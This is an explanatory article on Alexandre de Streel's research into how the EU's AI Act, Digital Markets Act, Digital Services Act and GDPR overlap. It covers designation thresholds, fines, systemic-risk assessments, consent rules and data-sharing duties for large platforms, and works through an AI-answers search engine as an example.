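# Alexandre de Streel on making the AI Act, DMA, DSA and GDPR work together

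## De Streel's work and the four laws it connects

The European Union regulates large digital companies through several laws that it wrote separately and for different purposes. Four of them matter most to a big platform that uses personal data and builds AI into its services: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act. A single product can fall under all four. Alexandre de Streel, a professor of European law at the University of Namur in Belgium, studies how these laws fit together and what regulators should do when their aims conflict. He usually writes with co-authors.

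De Streel is also academic director of the digital research programme at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. He is a visiting professor at the College of Europe in Bruges and at Sciences Po in Paris, according to CERRE's profile page *Alexandre de Streel*. He worked for the Belgian deputy prime minister, Belgium's permanent representation to the EU and the European Commission, and he chaired the expert group that advised the Commission on the online platform economy. His papers mostly address the people who write and enforce the rules, so companies will have to work out many of the practical steps of compliance themselves.

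His main papers on the fit between laws and between regulators, from 2022 to September 2026, are these:

- January 2022: Giorgio Monti and de Streel, *Improving EU Institutional Design to Better Supervise Digital Platforms*.
- January 2025: Marco Bassini, Mariateresa Maggiolino and de Streel, *Better Law-Making and Evaluation for the EU Digital Rulebook*.
- March 2025: Monti and de Streel, *Interplay between the DMA and other Regulations*, and Richard Feasey, Monti and de Streel, *DMA@1: Looking Back and Ahead*.
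- November 2025: de Streel and Zach Meyers, CERRE's director of research, *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness*.
- February 2026: de Streel and Monti (2026), *DMA Regulatory Interplays*.
- June 2026: Meyers and de Streel, CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026).
- September 2026: Meyers and de Streel (2026), *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*.

CERRE also lists *DMA@2: Towards Stronger Governance and Evaluation?*, from April 2026, among his publications. This work focuses most on the DMA, especially where it interacts with the GDPR, and covers the AI Act more briefly.

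### Who supports the research

CERRE's members include regulators, universities and companies, including some companies that the DMA binds. Amazon, Apple and Google supported the February 2026 paper. So did DuckDuckGo, Mozilla and Qualcomm, and the Dutch, French and Greek regulators ACM, Arcep and EETT. The June paper's supporters included Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Amazon, Booking.com and Microsoft also supported the September paper, as did regulators including Italy's AGCOM and Ireland's ComReg. Support can mean money or input. According to CERRE's brochure *Shaping Policy and Regulation for Competitive and Green Democracies* (2026), companies and public institutions can sponsor projects but regulatory agencies cannot. Regulators do pay membership fees. Fees from all members made up 46% of CERRE's revenue in 2024, and its other main source of income is contributions to research projects.

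CERRE says all its research meets "the strictest academic independence", and each paper carries a notice that the views are the authors' own. Under CERRE's *Policy on Transparency and Independence*, sponsors may comment on drafts. The authors must consider the comments but may reject them, and a senior academic reviews each piece of research. The policy also requires sponsors and academics to communicate only through CERRE's staff. This appears to conflict with the brochure, which offers members who join a project's steering committee the chance to "engage directly with the academic authors".

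None of this shows that sponsors shaped the conclusions. Some passages would hardly please gatekeepers. For example, Meyers and de Streel advise treating calls for deregulation critically when they come mainly from large incumbents and smaller firms oppose them. Other recommendations would suit gatekeepers well, such as wider use of safe harbours, which are compliance methods that regulators will presume to be lawful. The sponsorship is a reason to check the arguments, and the papers explain them openly enough for readers to do so.

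### The four laws

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. It protects people when others use their personal data, and it lets such data move freely within the EU. It covers organisations of almost every kind and size in the EU, and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, for each use of personal data. It may collect only the data its purpose requires, must keep the data secure, and must respond when people ask to see, correct, delete or move their data. National data protection authorities enforce the law. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the authorities sit, settles disputes between them.

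The DMA aims to keep markets contestable, so that rivals have a real chance to enter and grow, and to ensure fairness towards the businesses and users that depend on large platforms. It binds only gatekeepers, the companies that the Commission has designated because businesses depend on them to reach users. Its duties apply to the core platform services named in each designation, such as a search engine, an app store or a messaging app. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data across its services without the user's consent or rank its own products more favourably than rivals' products. It must also let users install competing app stores and take their data elsewhere. The Commission is the only public enforcer, but national competition authorities can help it investigate, and private parties can sue in national courts.

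The DSA deals with illegal content, transparency and harm to society on online services, but leaves other EU and national laws to define what content is illegal. All intermediary services have basic obligations, hosting services and online platforms have more, and very large platforms and search engines have the most. Companies in this top tier must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to fundamental rights, and must pay for independent audits. The Commission enforces these top-tier duties, while national regulators called digital services coordinators supervise most other services. By November 2025, the Commission had issued 23 decisions designating very large platforms and two designating very large search engines, and had withdrawn one designation, according to the European Commission's *The application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*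 (2025). A service can reach this tier quickly. The shopping platform Temu opened in the EU in April 2023 and reported about 93.7 million monthly users there by October 2024.

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) restates the Act's aims, which are to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act covers companies that provide AI systems or models in the EU, wherever they are based, and many organisations that use AI systems. The duties depend on the risk. The Act bans some practices, imposes detailed requirements on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Providers of general-purpose AI models,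 which can do many tasks and go into many products, have separate duties.

The 2026 regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable and who enforces it. The law firm Cooley sets out the dates. The original bans have applied since February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 and the chatbot rule since August 2026. Most stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to comply, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028. National market surveillance authorities enforce much of the Act, but the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the AI Office alone also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine and, with some exceptions, systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose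 model. For the biggest platforms, the Commission therefore now enforces the DMA, the top tier of the DSA and much of the AI Act, while national authorities still enforce the GDPR.

The table gives the thresholds and the maximum fines in the four laws. Percentages refer to a company's worldwide annual turnover.

| Law | Threshold for designation or the strictest duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
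| DMA (Articles 3 and 30) | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year; the same core platform service in at least three member states; and, in each of the last three years, at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | 10%, or 20% for a repeat of the same or a similar breach within eight years |
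| DSA (Articles 33 and 74) | At least 45 million average monthly users in the EU | 6% |
| AI Act (Articles 51, 99 and 101) | For general-purpose models with systemic risk: more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in training | €35 million or 7% for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by model providers; €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information to authorities |
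| GDPR (Article 83) | None | €20 million or 4% for the most serious breaches; €10 million or 2% for others |

Where the table pairs a sum with a percentage, the higher amount is the maximum, except that the AI Act applies the lower one to smaller companies. The DSA threshold represents about a tenth of the EU's population, and user numbers alone decide whether a service counts as very large. The DMA thresholds only create a presumption, which a company can try to rebut, and the European Commission can designate a company that falls below them after a market investigation. Under the AI Act, training compute above the threshold also creates a presumption, in this case that a model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission explains "systemic risk" under the AI Act as large-scale harm from the most advanced models, whereas the DSA ties the term to how very large services work and how people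 use them. A company can therefore face a systemic-risk assessment under one law but not the other.

A company that breaks several of these laws with one product can face several fines. Article 99 of the AI Act, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, directs authorities to take account of fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct under other EU or national laws, but it does not cap the total.

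### Three kinds of overlap

In the June 2026 CERRE paper, Meyers and de Streel sort the overlaps between digital laws into three kinds. One is a true conflict, where a company cannot obey one law without breaking another. They regard true conflicts as the most serious threat to legal certainty and investment, but a rare one, because lawmakers remove most of them while negotiating a bill. They give no example of such a conflict.

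In other cases a company can obey both laws, but their aims conflict and the legislator has not settled how to balance them. For instance, the DMA requires gatekeepers to open their systems to other firms, which can create security holes if done carelessly. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, requires makers of operating systems to ensure a minimum level of security. The DMA has exemptions for privacy and security but does not explain in detail how they work. Meyers and de Streel find no clear answer in the DMA on whether a gatekeeper must make a change that would greatly help competition but slightly weaken privacy. They see a similar tension between the GDPR, which treats personal data as a matter of fundamental rights, and the DMA's data portability rules, which treat it partly as an economic resource. The Commission and the EDPB have drafted joint guidelines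 on how those two laws interact.

The remaining kind is duplication, where two laws pursue the same aim but one is stricter or more detailed. For example, Article 19a of Germany's competition act can cover the same business practices as the DMA. A company knows what to do in this case, since it can follow the stricter rule, but it still pays for repeated reporting and for adapting its product to different national standards.

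Meyers and de Streel concentrate on the tensions between aims because they consider them common and a source of significant uncertainty. Two regulators can investigate the same facts and reach different results. Firms may drop a new idea when they cannot tell whether it is lawful, and large global companies can afford legal advice that smaller European ones cannot. A company can also invoke one aim, such as security, to escape a duty that serves another. The reasoning is plausible but rests on examples. The paper contains no count of such tensions and no measure of the innovation lost to them.

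The line between a tension and a conflict is also less firm than the classification suggests. Meyers and de Streel note that people can disagree about whether a company can comply with two laws at all, and at what cost. If two regulators read their laws strictly enough, they could turn a manageable tension into a contradiction, so their interpretation matters nearly as much as the legal texts.

They cite three figures to show the scale of the problem. Nearly 90 EU laws regulate the digital sector, according to the Brussels think tank CEPS. The Commission says the DSA alone interacts with 54 other EU acts. More than 270 authorities deal with the sector at national and EU level, according to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

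These figures show how much there is to coordinate, but not how often the laws clash. The European Commission found that most of the 54 acts complement the DSA, for example by defining what counts as illegal content, and that only a small number impose similar duties in parallel. The number of authorities is high partly because the EU has 27 member states. The 270 authorities average about ten per country, and many do the same job in different countries. Networks such as the EDPB already link authorities of the same type. Cooperation between different types of regulator, such as data protection and competition authorities, is much less developed, and platforms subject to all four laws need it most.

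## Working out which laws apply to AI on a large platform

The June 2026 CERRE paper by Meyers and de Streel gives companies no checklist, but it contains the parts of one. Put in order, they would have a company:

1. identify the service and check how the Commission has designated it under each law;
2. list the duties that each law attaches to the service;
3. sort each overlap into a conflict, a tension between aims or a duplication;
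4. look for a clause that ranks one law above the other, or says that one applies "without prejudice" to the other;
5. if no clause settles the matter, read the two laws so that it can comply with both.

This section applies de Streel's method to a search engine that shows AI-generated answers above its links, an example that does not come from his papers. In this example, the Commission has designated the search engine under both the DMA and the DSA, and the company that runs it also built the general-purpose model behind the answers. Google Search, which uses Google's Gemini models, fits this description.

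### The service and its designations

A company can be a gatekeeper under the DMA for some of its services but not others. Microsoft is a gatekeeper for Windows and LinkedIn, but in February 2024 the Commission decided not to designate Bing. The DMA's duties for search engines would therefore cover AI answers on Google Search but not on Bing, even though Bing is a very large search engine under the DSA.

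The company must also decide whether the answers are part of the search engine or a separate service. The DMA High-Level Group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*, which European networks of regulators wrote in December 2025 to advise the Commission, treats both as possible. Article 2 of the DMA defines search results as information in any format that a search engine returns in response to a query, and it expressly includes direct answers. An AI summary on the results page fits that definition well, but a separate chat tab fits it less well because a conversation there may never draw on the search index.

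### The duties under each law

| Law | Why it applies | Main duties for the AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| DMA | The answers form part of a designated search engine | Rank the company's own products no more favourably than rivals' products; apply fair and transparent ranking conditions; follow the rules on consent and on sharing search data |
| DSA | The search engine is very large | Assess and reduce systemic risks every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them; pay for independent audits; offer a recommender option that does not use profiling |
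| AI Act, for the model | The company provides a general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content; if the model poses systemic risk, evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents |
| AI Act, for the system | The company provides the AI system that users see | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious; mark generated content in a machine-readable way |
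| GDPR | Queries and training data include personal data | Have a legal ground for each use; explain the use; respond to requests for access, correction or deletion |

If the search company licensed the model from another firm, that firm would normally have the legal duties that apply to the model, and the search company would have the rest.

Complying with one of these laws does not satisfy the others. Bassini, Maggiolino and de Streel (2025), in *Better Law-Making and Evaluation for the EU Digital Rulebook*, note that the AI Act gives only limited guidance on how to reconcile large training datasets with data protection law. Data protection authorities were still debating which legal ground could cover such training. So a company that publishes the training summary required by the AI Act still needs a legal ground for the training under the GDPR.

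### Where the DMA and the DSA support each other

No two duties in the table are plainly impossible to meet together, which fits Meyers and de Streel's view that true conflicts are rare. Much of the overlap between the DMA and the DSA is helpful, and de Streel and Monti describe the two laws as complementary.

De Streel and Monti give rankings and recommender systems as an example. The DMA is meant to let business users compete on fair terms, while the DSA is meant to help people understand and influence what a service shows them. Both goals call for openness about how the system chooses, so de Streel and Monti want the same technical and disclosure standards under both laws. For AI answers, a single explanation of how the system picks the sources it cites could serve both publishers and users.

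Manipulative design is another shared concern. A deceptive screen can harm users and strengthen the gatekeeper by making it harder to switch to a rival. The DSA's explicit ban, in Article 25, covers only online platforms, so a very large search engine would instead have to address manipulative design through its risk assessment. The DMA High-Level Group counts five laws that bear on manipulative AI interfaces: the DSA, the DMA, the AI Act, the GDPR and the EU directive on unfair commercial practices. It wants regulators to agree on what counts as "clear and comprehensible" disclosure under all of them.

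The DSA requires platforms to disclose who is behind an advert and whom it targets. The DMA requires gatekeepers to be open with advertisers and publishers, and it limits how they combine personal data. If the company sold advertising space inside its AI answers, both sets of rules would matter.

De Streel and Monti also suggest that evidence from DSA risk assessments could inform DMA investigations. For instance, an assessment of how the AI answers select news sources might help investigators see whether the company favours its own services. De Streel and Monti do not explain how regulators would transfer evidence from one case to the other. This could be difficult, since the June CERRE paper reports that regulators regularly run into limits on sharing evidence. Anyone can read the published versions of the assessments, but companies may remove confidential information from them.

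### Where their aims pull apart

The two laws can also conflict. Suppose the search company limits health answers to a list of trusted sources to reduce the risk of dangerous advice, and the list includes its own health service. The DSA gives the company a reason to keep the list short, while the DMA gives it a reason to let rivals in. De Streel and Monti's general principle is that remedies under one law should not undermine the aims of the other. The company could follow it by publishing quality criteria that any source can meet and applying them to its own service too. The principle does not settle how far the company may limit competition for a given gain in safety.

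Meyers and de Streel use app stores as an example of tension between the DMA and the DSA. The DMA allows new app stores onto phones and lets users download apps directly from the web. The DSA requires certain platforms, which could include app stores, to identify the traders who sell through them. Meyers and de Streel worry that careless implementation could let in sellers who damage consumers' trust, and they want regulators to coordinate the two laws.

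The DSA adds to this worry by exempting micro and small enterprises from the duty to check traders. A new app store might therefore not have to make these checks, and a direct download may involve no store at all. A gatekeeper can still obey both laws, but the risk is that users move from a store that checks its traders to one that does not.

### Clauses that rank the laws

Some EU laws include clauses that specify which law takes precedence in a conflict. The Data Act and the Data Governance Act, two laws on sharing and reusing data, give way to data protection law. Meyers and de Streel object that such clauses rarely define what counts as a conflict. A clause clearly applies when a company cannot obey both laws, but it may not apply when obeying both is only expensive or defeats part of one law's purpose.

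The four laws in the example mostly use "without prejudice" clauses instead. The DMA applies without prejudice to the GDPR and the DSA, among other laws (Recital 12), and the AI Act likewise leaves the GDPR intact. Such a clause stops a company from using one law as an excuse to ignore another. It doesn't help with the list of trusted health sources, because it confirms that both laws apply without specifying how to balance them.

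The last step is to read the laws compatibly. Meyers and de Streel rely on *Malta v Commission*, a 2018 judgment in which the EU's General Court held that authorities must apply two laws of equal rank in a way that is consistent with both. They admit that this does not always give a clear answer, since there may be several ways to reconcile two laws. In the search example, a company could reasonably open its list of health sources to all qualified publishers, or drop the list and add warnings to its answers. A safety regulator might prefer the first option and a competition regulator the second.

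### Systemic risk under the DSA and the AI Act

The DSA and the AI Act can both require the search company to assess systemic risk. In a 2025 study for the European Parliament, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, Graux, Garstka and colleagues identify this overlap as a problem for very large platforms and search engines, especially when they offer general-purpose models through their services.

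The DSA's list of systemic risks covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and harm to health, minors and well-being. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, gives overlapping examples of systemic risks under the AI Act: harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security. But the AI Act's recitals also mention cyberattacks, the loss of human control over a model and help with building weapons, which a search engine's DSA assessment may barely address.

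Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent duplicate work. Under it, models and systems embedded in a very large platform or search engine are subject to the DSA's risk-management framework. Authorities should then presume that the company has met the "corresponding" duties of the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

For the AI answers, the company could therefore argue that its DSA work on election misinformation also counts under the AI Act. It could not argue this for weapons or cyberattacks if its DSA assessment left them out. The DSA also has no equivalent of the AI Act's training summary or copyright policy, so the presumption should not extend to those duties. If the company also sells the model to other businesses, its search engine's risk assessment covers little of what those customers might do with it.

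The presumption has two weaknesses. It appears in a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself. It also leaves "corresponding" undefined, much as ranking clauses leave "conflict" undefined. Meyers and de Streel do not discuss recital 118, but their criticism of ranking clauses applies well to it. The safest course for the company is to do one assessment that covers both lists of risks and record which parts meet the requirements of which law.

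### What the AI Omnibus changed

The original AI Act gave the AI Office powers over AI systems that a company built on its own general-purpose model, while national authorities supervised most others. Many countries were slow to set up this national supervision. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states.

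The Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the EU approved in mid-2026, placed AI in very large platforms and search engines under the AI Office alone. The change matters most when a platform uses someone else's model. National authorities would previously have supervised the search company's AI answers if it had licensed its model, but the AI Office now supervises them whether the company built the model or licensed it.

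After the Omnibus, the search company must still comply with the DSA and the AI Act separately, but the Commission now enforces both for this feature, so one institution can decide how far a DSA risk assessment also counts under the AI Act. As the June CERRE paper points out, the Commission's departments must coordinate well to do this, because different departments handle different laws.

### AI assistants that stand alone

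It is harder to work out which laws apply when the AI is not part of a search page. The DMA covers AI that is part of a core platform service, but its list of those services does not include generative AI or chatbots. In October 2025, Graux and colleagues concluded that this omission limited the DMA's practical effect on AI. Two months later, the DMA High-Level Group said regulators still needed to clarify how far the law covers AI services.

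The DMA's existing category of virtual assistants might cover some chatbots. The law defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests or questions and, on that basis, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot that books a hotel or orders food looks much like this, but one that only writes and answers questions does not. Even if a chatbot fits the category, the DMA's duties don't apply until the Commission designates both the chatbot and its provider.

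Under the DSA, a chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine. With enough users, it could become a very large one, which would bring further DSA duties and supervision by the AI Office. By November 2025, the Commission had designated only two search engines as very large, Google Search and Bing, both of them conventional.

The High-Level Group's paper contains most of the case for bringing AI services under the DMA. AI assistants are becoming a main way for businesses to reach users, and gatekeepers are building them into products that people already have. This gives gatekeepers the chance to favour their own assistants and makes it harder for users to switch. A few companies also control most of the cloud computing that AI needs. Gatekeepers also collect data on how people use their AI and use it to improve the product, which attracts more users. The group thinks exclusive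 access to this data could give gatekeepers an advantage that rivals cannot match.

Bassini and colleagues are less sure that large datasets give a company an advantage in AI, because developers can also use non-personal data and synthetic data, which computers generate. The two papers are partly about different kinds of data. Synthetic data may replace much of what a developer needs to train a model, but it is a weaker substitute for a record of what millions of users asked and which answers they accepted. If that record matters most, the case for regulation is stronger.

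The High-Level Group's paper also mentions an argument against a separate category for AI. The argument is that companies use AI in so many kinds of service across digital markets that regulators would do better to treat it as a general-purpose technology and apply the existing categories to whatever AI they contain.

In late April 2026 the Commission published its first review of the DMA and concluded that the law needed no fundamental revision for now. The review did not change the list of core platform services, since adding a service takes new legislation. De Streel (2026), in *Lessons from the European Commission's first DMA Review Report*, calls the decision not to revise the law "a wise choice", because enforcement is still at an early stage and the United States is putting pressure on the EU. He is more critical of the Commission's praise for its own law, which he compares to students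 marking their own exams, and he wants an independent body to do future reviews.

De Streel does not mention AI in that article, so his support for the decision does not show that he opposes covering chatbots. In February 2026, he and Monti remarked in passing that the DMA "might extend" to services that use AI, without saying whether it should. In a September 2026 paper, Meyers and de Streel argue that regulation can promote innovation where a few companies have enough market power to hold it back, and they use the DMA as an example. They also warn against regulating a young market before anyone has identified a failure in it. They point out that ChatGPT came from OpenAI, a company few people had considered a global technology leader. By this reasoning, the Commission would need evidence that AI assistants already give some companies lasting control over access to users before applying the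 DMA to them. The case is easier to make for an assistant that a gatekeeper installs on every phone than for a popular chatbot from a newer company.

### What de Streel says about the AI Act itself

De Streel says little directly about the AI Act in his January 2025 and September 2026 papers, and neither paper examines in detail how it overlaps with the DMA or the DSA. The January paper evaluates the DMA, the DSA and the GDPR, and mentions the AI Act mainly for comparison. Bassini and colleagues note, for example, that under the GDPR an organisation adjusts its safeguards to the risks of what it does with data, while the AI Act mostly sorts systems into risk categories with fixed duties. They also present the AI Act as evidence that the EU wants to regulate first and benefit from doing so.

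By September 2026 that benefit looked doubtful. Meyers and de Streel observe that few other countries have copied the AI Act, which makes the EU's standards more likely to put its own companies at a disadvantage. They also dislike the precedent set by the delays to the Act. The EU postponed some duties because industry-led technical standards were not ready, and companies might now work slowly on future standards in the hope of further delays.

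Meyers and de Streel's most practical comments concern the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission has said that it will trust companies that sign the code more and send more requests for information to those that do not. Meyers and de Streel first criticise this treatment as a way to turn guidance into detailed rules "through the back door". Three pages later, they recommend it as a good example of rewarding companies that engage with regulators. The two passages are hard to reconcile. Rewarding companies that sign puts the others at a disadvantage, and the paper does not say how large that disadvantage can grow before a voluntary code becomes compulsory in practice. The search company would have to consider that disadvantage when deciding whether to sign the code for its own model.

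## Complying with the DMA and the GDPR together

Under the GDPR, most companies can choose from six legal grounds for using personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the company's own legitimate interests. A gatekeeper, such as the search company in the previous section, has less choice, because Article 5(2) of the DMA restricts four practices:

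- using personal data from other firms' services, where those firms use the gatekeeper's platform, to provide advertising;
- combining personal data from a core platform service with data from other services;
- using data from a core platform service in a separate service of the gatekeeper, or the reverse;
- signing users in to other services in order to combine their data.

A gatekeeper needs the user's consent for these practices, unless the processing is necessary to comply with a legal obligation, protect vital interests or perform a public task. It cannot rely on a contract or on legitimate interests.

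If the search company wanted its AI answers to draw on what a user writes in its email service, it would normally have to ask for the user's consent. If it used only what people type into the search engine to improve that same engine, Article 5(2) of the DMA would not apply, and the company could rely on any legal basis under the GDPR that fits.

### Whether the DMA displaces the GDPR

Lawyers disagree about whether this restriction makes the DMA a *lex specialis*, or special law, in relation to the GDPR. Under that doctrine, the more specific of two conflicting laws takes precedence. De Streel and Monti argue that the DMA is not a special law, because Article 5(2) expressly states which GDPR grounds a gatekeeper cannot use, so the doctrine is not needed to reach that result, and the GDPR applies unchanged under the rest of the DMA. They add that a gatekeeper relying on consent must meet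 the conditions of both laws, and that an extra condition in one law does not override the other.

The competition scholar Alba Ribera Martínez takes the opposite view in Wolters Kluwer's *Great Expectations Placed on the Draft of the EDPB-EC's Joint Guidelines*. She agrees that the two laws apply in parallel but still considers the DMA a special law, citing the same loss of legal grounds as her example.

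De Streel and Monti's first reason is not a full answer to her objection, since much of what lawyers mean by a special law is a specific rule that narrows a general one. A better argument for them is that the two laws do not conflict here. The GDPR lets a company choose among several legal grounds but does not entitle it to any particular one, so a gatekeeper that obtains valid consent breaches neither law. Article 8(1) of the DMA also supports their position, because it requires the measures gatekeepers take to comply with the DMA to comply with the GDPR too.

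Whether the DMA counts as a special law matters little for Article 5(2), because on either view the gatekeeper would have to ask for consent. It matters more for the duties to share data. If the whole DMA were a special law, a gatekeeper could argue that its duty to share data excused it from protecting that data.

CCIA Europe (2025), a trade association for technology companies, asked regulators to reaffirm that the GDPR takes precedence when the DMA requires data sharing. It relies partly on Article 8(1) of the DMA, but that article only requires gatekeepers to comply with both laws. Giving the GDPR general priority would also make it easier for gatekeepers to cite privacy as a reason to keep rivals out.

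### Pay or consent

Some platforms have offered users a choice between agreeing to personalised advertising and paying for a version without it. In April 2024 the EDPB issued an opinion on this "pay or consent" model under the GDPR. It considered that large platforms should usually offer a third option, so that users could choose between:

1. a paid version that collects only the data needed to run the service;
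2. a free version with advertising that uses less personal data;
3. a free version with behavioural advertising, which uses more.

De Streel and Monti find the EDPB's reasoning inconsistent. The EDPB repeats in its opinion that personal data "cannot be considered a tradeable commodity", yet users who choose among the three versions are deciding how much data to give in exchange for a service. The EDPB could reply that the second version removes the link between data and price, because a user can refuse behavioural advertising and still pay nothing. This is a fair defence of the model, but it supports the claim about tradeable data less well, because the second version is still funded partly by using some personal data and the first charges users to keep their data private.

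The DMA leads to a similar result in a different way. A gatekeeper that asks for consent under Article 5(2) must offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent service. In its April 2025 decision against Meta, the Commission found that if the version for consenting users is free, the alternative should in principle be free too. A gatekeeper can still sell a subscription, but not as a substitute for the free alternative.

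The European Commission and EDPB's draft *Guidelines on the interplay between the DMA and the GDPR* (October 2025) add detail on how gatekeepers must ask for consent. The alternative service for users who refuse must have the same features and quality, except where a loss of quality follows directly from not having the data. Refusing must be as easy as accepting, and after a refusal the gatekeeper must wait a year before asking again for the same purpose. It must also get separate consent for each purpose. Personalising content, personalising adverts and developing services count as three purposes.

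De Streel and Monti call this a complex exercise, and its aims conflict. Separate questions give users more control but also more to read, and tired users may click whatever ends the questions. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that the draft is unrealistic about how much users know or care about these laws. The draft lets a gatekeeper combine its GDPR and DMA requests into one sequence of screens when their purposes are the same, which removes some of the repetition.

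### Testing whether choice screens work

De Streel and Monti use an Italian case to argue that regulators should find out whether consent screens work. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, was concerned that Google nudged people towards agreeing to more data use than they might otherwise have chosen. The AGCM acted under consumer law and closed the case in November 2025 by accepting commitments from Google. Google will explain more fully what consent involves, let users limit their consent to certain services and email them about their choices. The AGCM consulted the Commission's DMA staff, and the commitments are meant to satisfy the DMA as well.

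The decision includes pictures of the new screens. The AGCM checked that the new screens complied with the law and held a market test of the commitments, but it did not require Google to show that the screens would help people choose. De Streel and Monti find this puzzling. They are also sceptical about the emails, which the AGCM assumed, without evidence, would repair the harm done by the earlier screens.

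De Streel and Monti propose making gatekeepers explain why they chose a design and how they tested it. The DMA and the GDPR already provide a basis for this, since both require companies to be able to demonstrate compliance. They also suggest that regulators, gatekeepers and others work out a common approach to choice screens. Similar screens on every platform could be easier for users and cheaper for companies.

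The proposal is sound, but its value depends on what the tests measure. Platforms can easily count how many people click "accept", but a high number could mean that the screen is clear or that it is manipulative. De Streel and Monti say they want users to understand what they agree to, which suggests showing users the screen and then asking them which services will share their data. They do not propose a particular test or a pass mark. Since a gatekeeper gains from acceptance, it would also make sense for someone else to check how it ran the test.

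### Who is responsible when data moves

Other parts of the DMA require gatekeepers to open their systems to other businesses or share data with them. The other business then usually becomes a controller under the GDPR, meaning that it decides why and how it uses the data and is responsible for that use. The gatekeeper remains responsible for its own handling of the data. The table shows how the draft guidelines and the GDPR divide these responsibilities.

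| DMA article | What the gatekeeper must provide | The gatekeeper's part in data protection | The other business's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6(4) | Users can install other firms' apps and app stores on its operating system | Protect the data it handles itself; let apps show their own consent requests | Comply with the GDPR in its own way |
| 6(9) | Users, and third parties they authorise, can move users' data elsewhere | Check who is asking and whether the user authorised it; tell the user who receives the data | Have a legal ground for using what it receives, including data about other people |
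| 6(10) | Business users can get data from their use of the platform, including customers' personal data | Make it easy for customers to give and withdraw consent; name the recipients | Obtain the customers' consent |
| 6(11) | Rival search engines can get ranking, query, click and view data | Anonymise the personal data first | No GDPR duties if the data are truly anonymous |

Under Article 6(4), a gatekeeper may take steps to protect users' security, but it should choose the effective GDPR measures that least obstruct other apps and stores. It also should not dictate how app developers comply with the GDPR. CCIA Europe argues that gatekeepers that compete on privacy should be able to hold outside developers to the gatekeepers' own public privacy commitments where this is strictly necessary. De Streel and Monti agree that gatekeepers may differ in how much privacy they offer, as long as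 they comply with both laws, but they do not say that a gatekeeper may impose its standard on everyone else. Under the draft, a gatekeeper would have to name the EU law behind each protective measure and explain why no other effective measure would do, so its own promise to users would not be enough to justify a measure.

The right to move data in Article 6(9) of the DMA goes well beyond the GDPR's. It applies whatever legal ground the gatekeeper used to process the data, as the overview *EU Digital Laws* points out, whereas the GDPR's right covers only data processed under consent or a contract. According to Baker Botts' *EDPB and European Commission Issue Joint Guidelines*, the DMA right also covers data that a gatekeeper gathers by observing users, and it allows continuous, real-time transfer. The law firm adds that the gatekeeper does not need consent for the transfer, because the DMA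 makes the transfer a legal obligation, which is a legal ground for processing under the GDPR.

Some of the data may concern other people. A user's message history, for example, includes messages from friends who did not request the transfer. Under the draft, a gatekeeper may have to give the recipient tools to filter out such data.

Consent matters more under Article 6(10). A hotel that takes bookings through a gatekeeper's platform could ask the gatekeeper for data about guests who used its page there, but it would need the guests' consent. The gatekeeper controls the screens where the hotel could ask for consent, so the hotel depends on it for a workable way to ask. De Streel and Monti want the guidelines to describe such processes step by step, so each business knows what to expect from the gatekeeper. They also want both sides to know who will respond if data leaks. The gatekeeper's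 reputation could suffer even when the business user caused the leak.

Article 6(11) involves the hardest trade-off of the four. Rival search engines need to see what people search for and click on, but a search for a rare disease in a small town could identify someone even without a name attached. As a gatekeeper removes more of these unusual searches, the data become safer but less useful to rivals. De Streel and Monti note the argument that a strict reading of anonymisation could defeat the article's purpose, and they leave it to regulators to weigh privacy against usefulness to rivals.

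### What the draft guidelines leave uncertain

De Streel and Monti welcome several of the draft's suggestions as a guide to what regulators expect. A gatekeeper should keep records of its security measures and the reasons for each, the data that users can move, and the data that business users can obtain. These records would help it demonstrate compliance.

They consider three other suggestions too demanding and without a clear basis in law:

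- regular reminders to users about their choices on moving data;
- tools that let the company receiving data contact other people who appear in it;
- prominent, dedicated screens for moving data.

On the last of these, de Streel and Monti accept that gatekeepers do not make the portability option easy to find, which may explain why few people use it. But they think other companies may be better placed to tell users about it. A company that would receive the data has a reason to advertise the option, while the gatekeeper has almost none. A small rival may have no way to reach the gatekeeper's users, though, which is the problem the DMA is meant to solve. The legal basis for the screens is also firmer than de Streel and Monti suggest, because Article 6(9) requires "effective" portability and free tools to support it, and a tool that users cannot find is hardly effective. Their objection is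 stronger for the reminders, which the article does not mention.

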